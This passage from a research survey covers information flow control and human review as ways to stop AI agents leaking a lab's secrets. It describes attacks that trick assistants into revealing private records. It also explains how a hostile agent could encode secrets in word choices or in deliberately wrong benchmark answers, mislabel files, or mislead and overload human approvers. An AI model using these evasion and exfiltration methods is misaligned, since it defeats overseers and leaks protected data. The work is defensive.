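Automated reviewers have the same blind spot. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) built FlowSeal, which protects the private records that a personal assistant can read. Software outside the agent intercepts everything the agent tries to write or share. When necessary, it uses a language model to compare the proposed text with the protected records. That model doesn't see the agent's conversation, so an outsider who has persuaded the agent to cooperate hasn't influenced the model in the same way.

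FlowSeal did well against outsiders. In one attack, the outsider invites the agent to fill in its part of a shared document, so that the agent doesn't recognise a request for private information. FlowSeal cut this attack's leak rate from 52.2% to 0.5%. In another, the outsider asks the agent to tidy a list of real and invented records, and learns which are real from the ones the agent refuses to delete. On live Gmail and Notion accounts, this attack leaked 34.7% of the information under an earlier defence and none under FlowSeal. With FlowSeal, the agent finished 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best of the other defences.

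But Shim and colleagues assume that the agent would never leak on purpose. An agent that did could encode secret data in its choice between "began" and "started", and a model that compares meanings has no basis for rejecting either word.

### Taking choices away from the agent

The safest way to release something is to leave the agent less to choose.

| Release mechanism | What the agent still chooses | What the choice can carry | Main drawback |
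|---|---|---|---|
| Small typed answer | One of a few values | 1 bit for yes/no, 3 bits for a list of eight | No room to explain |
| Fixed template | The entry in each field | The sum over all fields | Can't describe anything unforeseen |
| Value recomputed by trusted code | Nothing, if the lab fixes the calculation, inputs and timing | Nothing from the agent | Works only for results a program can compute |
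| Free text with human approval | Facts, order and wording | Possibly hundreds of bits a page | Takes staff time and misses hidden codes |

Small typed answers are attractive because software can enforce their size, and a policy of the kind Costa and colleagues suggest can release them by type. Garby and colleagues object that such exemptions are hard to audit, because nobody can tell from a particular run whether a short answer was the intended release or a leak. In their own programming language, a program can raise the integrity of data only through an explicit command, so a reviewer can find every place where it happens. A lab could also require an explicit command to lower the label on a secret. Reviewers would then know where to look, but they still couldn't tell what a given answer encodes.

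Even a template with a few fixed choices can leak a secret over many reports. Suppose a public bug report has three fields: one of eight software versions, one of 64 error codes, and whether the fault is repeatable. Each report can then carry 3 + 6 + 1 = 10 bits, so 26 reports could carry a 256-bit key, much as the scores could. If trusted code copies the version and error code from a log that the agent can't edit, the agent controls only the repeatability field, which carries one bit per report.

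Having a trusted program recompute a value restricts the agent further. For a benchmark, the program could grade the model's stored answers and publish the score without any input from the agent that arranged the test. The lab would have to decide in advance which checkpoint and benchmark to use, and commit to publishing the result whatever it was. If the agent could instead choose which of 16 finished runs to publish, its choice could convey up to four bits of information.

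Even then, the model taking the test can influence the result. A model that has been exposed to a secret could deliberately answer some questions wrongly to reach a score that encodes the secret, and the trusted program would correctly calculate that score. Myers and colleagues closed this gap by requiring that the attacker influence neither the decision to release a value nor the value itself. The lab can reduce the risk by keeping credentials and research files away from the model during the test, but it can't remove what the model learned in training.

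Papers and unusual bug reports don't fit any of these forms. For those, the lab could have the agent supply the facts and a person write the text. The agent could then signal only through which facts it chose and how it ordered them.

### How many approvals would people have to give?

Human approval is useful only if people read what they approve. When requests come too often, people get used to them and start approving without thinking, which researchers call confirmation fatigue. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* therefore treats the number of requests as something to measure and reduce. It introduces Prudentia, an agent built on FIDES, and two measures:

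- **Human-in-the-loop load:** the number of times an agent needs a person's approval or endorsement, added up over all the tasks it finishes.
- **Task completion rate at k:** the share of tasks that the agent finishes with no more than k such interventions each.

FIDES doesn't give its planner the policies, so the planner may read an untrusted document it didn't need and then find its later tool calls blocked. Prudentia gives its planner the current context label and each tool's policy. It also instructs the planner to explain why it needs to open a variable, and to list the tool calls it expects to make afterwards, before opening it.

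Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse a document instead of approving each action that follows from it. Suppose a harmless email lists ten jobs, each needing a tool that requires a trusted context. A person would have to approve ten calls if the agent read the email without an endorsement, but endorsing it first lets the agent do all ten jobs without asking again.

The researchers tested four designs on the AgentDojo tasks. The table gives averages over five repetitions, and "alone" means without any human intervention.

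| Agent | Interventions, o4-mini | Finished alone, o4-mini | Interventions, GPT-5 | Finished alone, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop, approval for every serious action | 48.6 | 32.8% | 52.0 | 35.1% |
| Ordinary loop with labels | 34.6 | 42.5% | 40.4 | 43.4% |
| FIDES | 36.8 | 53.2% | 41.3 | 57.1% |
| Prudentia | 19.2 | 59.4% | 7.3 | 72.7% |

With GPT-5, Prudentia needed less than a fifth as many interventions as FIDES and finished about as many tasks overall. But with GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem before answering), it needed 23.8 interventions compared with 7.8 for FIDES, although it finished slightly more tasks. Prudentia also cost more to run, at about 3.9 cents per banking task with GPT-4o, compared with 1.5 cents for FIDES. These models are all old now, and the results suggest that models with stronger reasoning would plan better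 with the policies in mind.

No people took part in the experiment, so the figures measure how often an agent needs to ask for approval but not how well people judge its requests. The researchers counted each call that failed a label check and assumed that a person would approve it. They left out tasks the agent didn't finish, in which it often kept trying actions that the policy forbade, although real staff would receive those requests too.

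Prudentia lets people endorse data but not declassify it. The researchers considered adding declassification but decided against it because whether to release private information often depends heavily on the situation. They thought approving individual tool calls would account for this better than "blanket declassification". A lab also has good reason to prefer individual approvals. If a member of team A declassified the method file so that the agent could send one paragraph to a partner, the agent could then send the whole file anywhere. Approving only the message to the partner would release much less.

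The approval counts would probably be higher in a lab that distrusts its agent, because the lab would want to check every message that leaves team A, including those sent from a trusted context.

A hostile planner couldn't skip the approval step, because the label check triggers it. But the planner could still describe a request misleadingly, or send so many that the reviewer stops reading them. The researchers leave the design of the approval screen for later work, but suggest showing the data's labels and origin. That information comes from the label-tracking software, so the reviewer wouldn't have to rely on the agent's description.

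### What human output checkers do

Statistical agencies and health services have years of experience with a similar problem. They let researchers analyse confidential records inside a secure computer system, and staff check every table or chart before it leaves. *Understanding output checking* (Green, Ritchie and Smith, 2020), a report for the EU's statistical office, Eurostat, describes the usual arrangement. The system typically blocks internet access and file transfers, and researchers have to ask for each result to be released.

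Checkers look for results that reveal something about a person or company. They can apply some rules almost mechanically, such as a minimum number of people behind each figure. Other rules require data that isn't in the output. For example, a small town's total sales may be little more than the sales of its one large company. Green and colleagues note that this is almost impossible to see from the total alone. They add that human analysts show little interest in such checks, which software could do reliably.

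Rewording a result can also get it past a rule. A checker might block the statement that 0% of a group went to college, since it reveals something about every member. A researcher could instead report that 37% left school without qualifications and 63% gained school qualifications but nothing higher, which reveals the same fact but is much harder to spot.

Here too, releases that look harmless separately can reveal sensitive information together. Suppose one table gives the highest salary among people aged 18 to 23 as €25,000, and another gives the highest among those aged 18 to 24 as €35,000. Together they reveal that a 24-year-old earns €35,000. Green and colleagues call this problem unsolvable in theory, because a new result could combine with any past or future one. With N earlier results, comparing a new one with each of them takes N checks, and comparing it with every pair takes about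 N²/2. In practice, organisations compare a new result with a limited set, such as the same researcher's recent outputs.

OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on health records, has published unusually detailed figures on the workload. The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) reports 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022, with a median of five files each. Of 75 reviews that the checkers timed, about 55% took less than ten minutes and about 95% less than half an hour. The service answered 91% of requests within seven days. Two trained checkers examine each file independently and can approve it, ask for changes or reject it, according to OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests*.

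The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) also has two people check every output from its Secure Research Service, according to DARE UK's *SOAR*. ONS lists 868 current projects on the service.

There is much less evidence on mistakes. The UK TRE Community's *Streamlining manual output checking* (2023) calls manual checking "time-consuming and prone to errors" but gives no error rate. A service could estimate how often its checkers miss disclosures by planting known ones among its ordinary requests. A lab could test its own reviewers the same way.

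Software can do some of the checking. *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) describes ACRO, which runs standard tests as a researcher produces each result and flags failures for a human checker. The version it describes doesn't compare one table with another. The ONS has since also tried a semi-automated tool, and DARE UK reports that a further trial on scaling up output checking is still running.

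Some of these habits would work well in a lab. OpenSAFELY restricts log files and web-page reports because they can contain much more than the researcher needs to release (OpenSAFELY, *Updated output checking processes*). Northern Ireland's Honest Broker Service (HBS), which gives researchers access to health data, investigates any hidden data in an output as a possible breach (HBS, 2025). A lab could likewise accept only plain text and simple tables, and have software remove everything else.

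The comparison fails when someone deliberately hides data in the figures, because output checking mainly guards against accidents by trained researchers who want to follow the rules. The Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) notes that the checkers at OpenSAFELY don't have direct access to the raw records. They would therefore have trouble spotting a plausible figure that someone had altered to carry a code.

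OpenSAFELY's 447 requests also averaged only about one a day. If a lab's agents made 1,000 requests a day and two people each spent ten minutes on every request, the lab would need about 42 full-time reviewers. It would do better to send routine results through trusted code and have reviewers check only the few that need judgement.

One of those is the inside agent's question for the training software's developers about an undocumented feature that may conflict with team A's method. The agent could pick the feature from a list of the software's functions, and a member of team A could decide whether to ask about it and write the question personally. With 1,000 functions on the list, the agent's choice could still carry almost ten bits of information, which the lab would add to the running total.

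## Why has information flow control been so little used?

A lab that labelled its data and sent every release through a few trusted programs would be unusual. Researchers proposed tracking information flow more than 40 years ago, but *Challenges and Opportunities for Practical and Effective Dynamic Information Flow Tracking* (Brant, Shrestha and colleagues) reports that practical security systems still don't widely use it.

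Information flow control seems to have been little used mainly because few customers wanted labels enough to pay for them, and because the systems blocked or flagged too much harmless work. Labels have done better where one organisation controlled most of the software and had a pressing reason to track its data.

### Military computers that few people bought

In 1970, the US Air Force's Military Airlift Command flew mostly unclassified cargo and passengers, but a few of its missions were classified. It wanted staff without security clearances to use the same mainframe that held the classified records. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how the government tried to meet such requests. Lipner worked on the problem from the start and writes about it with some disappointment.

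James Anderson's 1972 study set out the requirements for a reference monitor and estimated that the lack of computers meeting them cost $100 million a year. The Air Force planned to rebuild Multics, an early time-sharing system, around a small security kernel, but the funding collapsed and the project had ended by 1976.

The Department of Defense then turned from commissioning its own systems to setting standards for commercial ones, which it published in 1983 as the Orange Book. Officials expected companies to start with class C2, which requires logging and user-set permissions but no labels. Companies would then add labels to reach class B1, which staff nicknamed "training wheels", and go on to build the more secure systems above it. Lipner gives the number of evaluations companies completed in each class.

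| Class | Labels required? | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 and C2 | No | 33 |
| B1 | Yes | 28 |
| B2, B3 and A1 | Yes, with stronger evidence that they work | 15 |

More than half of the evaluations were for classes that require labels, although companies often submitted several versions of one product. So companies did build labelled systems but struggled to sell them. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security system in 1990 because the market was too small. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system and gave it to a consulting firm. Even the government set a lower standard in a 1987 policy, when it asked agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems. By 2014, only one of the high-security systems was still on sale.

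The systems could also be very hard to use, so weak demand is only part of the explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory tried Bell and LaPadula's rules on military email, where people constantly read and write at different security levels, and found the result almost unusable. Designers could make such systems usable by exempting some "trusted processes" from the rules, but the exemptions undermined the mathematical case for the rules.

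Labels seem to have worked better at an Air Force computing centre in the Pentagon. Programmers with secret clearances wrote models there, and analysts ran them on top secret data. Information mostly had to move one way, as it does from an outside agent to an inside agent. A lab's researchers, who may switch between secret and public work all day, are more like the email users.

The military also had a simpler alternative, which was to give each level of secrecy its own network, as it still does. Separate networks waste hardware and make it awkward to move files, but they don't require an operating system that enforces labels. They probably became more attractive as computers became cheaper. At the time of Anderson's estimate, duplicating a computer meant buying another mainframe. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* (2005) attributes the lack of enforced labels in commercial products to high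 development costs and few users.

### Checkers that raised too many alarms

In Jif, a version of Java from the late 1990s, the programmer writes labels into the program, and the compiler rejects any program that might let a secret affect a public output, including through an implicit flow. Researchers used Jif for experimental programs such as an electronic voting system, but commercial programmers didn't take it up.

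In *Implicit Flows*, King, Hicks and colleagues tested the same kind of checking on six security functions from existing Java libraries, three for logging in to a server and three for cryptography. They labelled passwords and keys as secret and the output channels as public, and an extended version of Jif's checker inferred the labels in between.

The checker raised 887 alarms. The researchers examined them by hand and found 162 real leaks and 725 false alarms. All the false alarms were about implicit flows, and most concerned crashes that could never happen. Of 757 alarms about common kinds of crash, 706 were false. One program, for example, checks whether a user's key is acceptable and then sends a reply. If it crashed while sending the reply, the crash would reveal that the key was acceptable, so the checker raises an alarm unless it can prove that the code won't crash.

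This suggests that adding labels isn't always most of the work. King and colleagues labelled only the secrets and the outputs, and spent most of their effort examining alarms. Writing a whole program in Jif takes more effort, though, because the programmer has to label more of the code and often rearrange it to get it to compile.

The simplest way to avoid the false alarms is to ignore implicit flows. This would have removed all 725 but missed 145 of the 162 real leaks. Popular tools such as the "taint modes" of the Perl and Ruby languages, which flag untrusted input, ignore implicit flows despite the risk of missing leaks. FIDES does the same when it enforces only explicit secrecy.

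In *Securing the Foundations of Practical Information Flow Control*, Algehed (2019) argues that programmers wrote most existing software without flow checkers in mind, so a cautious checker will reject a lot of it even when it is secure. Better engineering can reduce these false rejections but can't eliminate them. A program can leak a secret through whether it finishes, and a checker that caught every such leak without rejecting any secure program would have to predict whether any program will finish, which is mathematically impossible. Algehed also attributes the limited use of information flow control to its need for special languages and tools.

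Programmers also need rules for releasing information. Zdancewic (2007), in *Research Statement*, notes that these rules may have to change while a program is running. For example, when an employee changes jobs, an administrator may need to grant them access to some data and revoke it for other data. Zdancewic adds that researchers had studied such changes well for access control but not for information flow.

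Information flow control has been little used despite a good deal of research. Geoffrey Smith's article on the obstacles that had kept it from much practical use points to a survey citing about 150 papers on secure information flow. Zdancewic's group had built several prototypes by 2007 but was only then turning to a full-scale language, about 30 years after Denning's work.

### New kernels and modified phones

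HiStar and Flume did not need a special programming language, but HiStar required organisations to adopt a new kernel, and Flume required them to run their programs under a separate monitor. Neither system became widely used. Some of HiStar's designers later carried its ideas into LIO, a Haskell library they helped create, which *Language-Based Agent Control* now uses for agents.

TaintDroid, published in 2010, tracked private data on Android phones. It labelled data such as the phone's location and number, and reported when an app sent labelled data over the network. In a test of 30 popular apps, 15 sent users' locations to advertising servers. The tracking slowed a demanding processor test by about 14%, which is noticeable but not prohibitive.

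TaintDroid found real leaks in unmodified apps with moderate overhead, but it didn't become part of standard Android. Users had to install a modified version of the whole operating system. Android later replaced the software component that TaintDroid had modified, so keeping TaintDroid working would have meant rebuilding much of it. This supports the idea that labels fail when they need changes in layers that somebody else controls. It also shows that people may use a tracker to investigate leaks without wanting it on every phone.

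### Where labels caught on

Some businesses use multilevel rules to protect systems from interference. *Multilevel Security*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of telephone companies, which want their billing systems to observe the switching systems but not affect them. The rule causes little trouble because the billing systems rarely need to send anything back.

A larger exception is Policy Zones, which Meta uses to limit what its software can use people's data for. For example, a rule might let software use someone's location to show nearby events but not to choose advertisements. In *Policy Zones*, Waye (2025) describes the tool as an information flow control system that Meta has deployed across its infrastructure.

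Meta adopted labels after simpler methods became too laborious. Meta (2024) explains that it had put checks at individual points where software used data, and had traced which data came from which to decide where the checks should go. This worked on a small scale, but staff had to audit too many separate pieces of data. Meta's label system, Policy Zones, instead controls data as software processes and transfers it. Although labels generally have a reputation for creating work, Meta judged that they would reduce it at the company's scale.

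The change was still difficult. Meta began with batch systems, which process large stores of data at once, and ran into "significant challenges" when it applied its designs for other software to a large project. Meta (2025) describes separate tools for tracing data and identifying what it contains, and says it wants to fix improper flows with little friction for engineers.

Meta had two advantages that most earlier projects lacked. It controls much of the software its data passes through, so it didn't have to persuade thousands of outside programmers to adopt labels. It also had privacy obligations to meet. An AI developer has similar control over its internal agents and an interest in protecting its secrets. But Policy Zones is mainly meant to keep data use within permitted purposes, so its success is little evidence that labels can contain a program that is trying to leak data.

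Office software has a simpler form of labelling. Companies that use Microsoft 365 can mark documents and emails with sensitivity labels such as "Confidential". When the Copilot assistant writes a document from several labelled ones, the new document takes the highest-ranking label among them. This resembles a join, but it doesn't combine the permissions. A document that draws on team A's and team B's secrets gets only one team's label, while a true join would limit it to people on both teams.

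Such labels protect data only if every part of the product enforces them. In early 2026, Microsoft confirmed a fault that had let Copilot Chat summarise emails in users' sent and draft folders that were marked confidential, despite policies meant to exclude them.

### What Microsoft has released for agents

FIDES is an attempt to bring finer labels to agents. In June 2026, Microsoft's documentation described it as experimental, available only in Python, and off by default. The released version labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted. It also labels content as public, private or "user identity", the strictest level, which is for things like credentials and personal data. For each tool, the developer can set the strictest level of data it may receive and whether it may run after the agent has read untrusted text.

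Three levels are too few for a lab with several secret projects. If team A's and team B's files are both private, and both teams' channels accept private data, the software will let an agent post team A's method in team B's channel. Microsoft's separate prototype for MCP tools supports lists of permitted readers, which would prevent this.

By default, FIDES blocks a call that breaks the policy, but a developer can set it to ask a person instead. Another setting tracks labels and records which calls FIDES would have blocked, without blocking any.

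Microsoft suggests that developers who are still prototyping skip FIDES if labelling would slow them down. It also says the approval requests are crude and the quarantined model can handle only one exchange at a time.

Microsoft has also worked with GitHub on labels for GitHub's MCP server. Data from public projects is labelled public and untrusted, and data from private projects is labelled private and trusted. GitHub's command-line coding agent can use these labels if a user turns on an experimental option, but the option covers only some of the tools on GitHub's server and none from other servers.

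These tools are for customers, and Microsoft's announcements don't discuss protecting its own model development. Meta also develops AI models, but it presents Policy Zones as a privacy system. Labs rarely publish details of their internal security, so a lab may use labels without having said so publicly.

### Do agents make labels cheaper?

Agents make information flow control easier to adopt in some ways. An agent makes all its tool calls through one program, so a lab can put a check there without rewriting every tool. MCP also has spare fields that can carry labels, and programs that don't support labels can ignore them. A lab could therefore introduce labels gradually, which was impossible with systems that required a new kernel.

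Adding an ordinary MCP server to Microsoft's labelling gateway still takes work. For each tool, someone has to describe the format of its results, write a function that works out their labels, and write or choose a policy. With 50 tools, that makes 150 small jobs, which is still far less work than labelling every program an agent might use.

Microsoft suggests a shortcut for tools whose makers have already described what the tools do. The software could always allow a tool that only reads data and can't reach the outside world. It could allow a tool that reads from the outside world only if every argument passed to it is public, and ask a person before running a destructive tool. This saves effort, but a wrong description would produce a wrong policy.

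Language models could also write labels and policies, just as a model wrote Tether's proofs, but no program can check a label the way Lean checks a proof. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that systems for turning written instructions into formal policies typically rely on a model's output without validating it. A hostile model could label the method file as public. As in ActPlane, a lab could let models tighten restrictions but require a person to approve any loosening.

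Agents may also increase the demand for labels. Military customers had to accept less convenient computers in return for security. A company that uses agents may already have people approving many of the agents' actions, and labels can make some of those approvals unnecessary, especially with a planner like Prudentia's. A system that saves people this work is much easier to sell than one that only adds restrictions.

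An agent has no fixed program to label. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. For this task, the agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. The software could clear the conversation before working out a new policy, but the agent would then lose what it had learned. If the software kept the conversation, untrusted text in it might influence the new policy.

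A tool's label can also become wrong when the tool changes. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that a tool might start forwarding data to an outside service while keeping the same name and accepting the same arguments. Restrictions can also be lost when one system passes a request to another. Suppose a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice, and the software records this correctly but gives the mail service a credential that permits sending any mail. If nothing checks the recipient before the request reaches the mail service, the agent can use the credential to send the summary to Bob.

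Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts", which would list everything a tool may read, send or change. Policies would then be easier to check, but somebody would have to keep the contracts accurate, because one that lists too much would block useful work and one that omits something would allow leaks. So using agents reduces the number of places where a lab has to install checks more than it reduces the work of keeping labels correct.

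### Labels that measure how much

Agents also make tracking less precise, because software can't determine which inputs a model used. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes replacing ordinary labels with graded ones, which would estimate how much information an output carries about each source. A message's label might show that it carries a lot of information about the experiment log and almost none about the method file.

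The paper doesn't specify how to calculate the amounts. One possibility, similar to the test that Siddiqui and colleagues used for dropping labels, is to compare how probable the model finds a text with and without a source:

score = log₂ (probability with the method file / probability without it)

If the agent writes "the run will restart at noon" and that sentence is equally probable with or without the file, the score is zero. Suppose instead that the agent is hiding a key from the file in its choice between "began" and "started". It is certain to write "began" if it has the file, and equally likely to write either word if it doesn't. The score is log₂ (1 / 0.5) = 1 bit, and a text with 256 such choices would score 256 bits. The calculation could therefore detect a code that a human reviewer would miss.

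A lab could release only texts that score at most k bits. Each released text would be at most 2ᵏ times as probable with the secret as without it, which limits how much the text can help an accomplice guess the secret. As with other releases, the lab would have to keep a running total across messages.

The calculation is much harder for models that reason before they answer. A hostile model could choose its code words in its private reasoning, and the probability of the final text would then depend on that reasoning. To get the true probability, the software would have to consider every line of reasoning that could have led to the same text. It would also have to remove notes and earlier replies that depend on the file, since they may contain the same secret.

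*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests two other lines of research. One is to remove or alter a source and measure how the agent's actions change. The other is to study the model's internal workings closely enough to build a simpler description of how it uses information, then track labels through that description. For trust labels, the paper adds that a digital signature could show that documentation came from a known maintainer. Somebody would still have to decide whether to trust the documentation.

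Even accurate graded labels would help with only some of a lab's work. They could let an agent that has read team A's method file tell staff that a run is on hold, because that message barely depends on the file. But a good diagnosis of the training failure may depend heavily on the file, so it would get a high score, and a member of team A would still have to decide who may see it.
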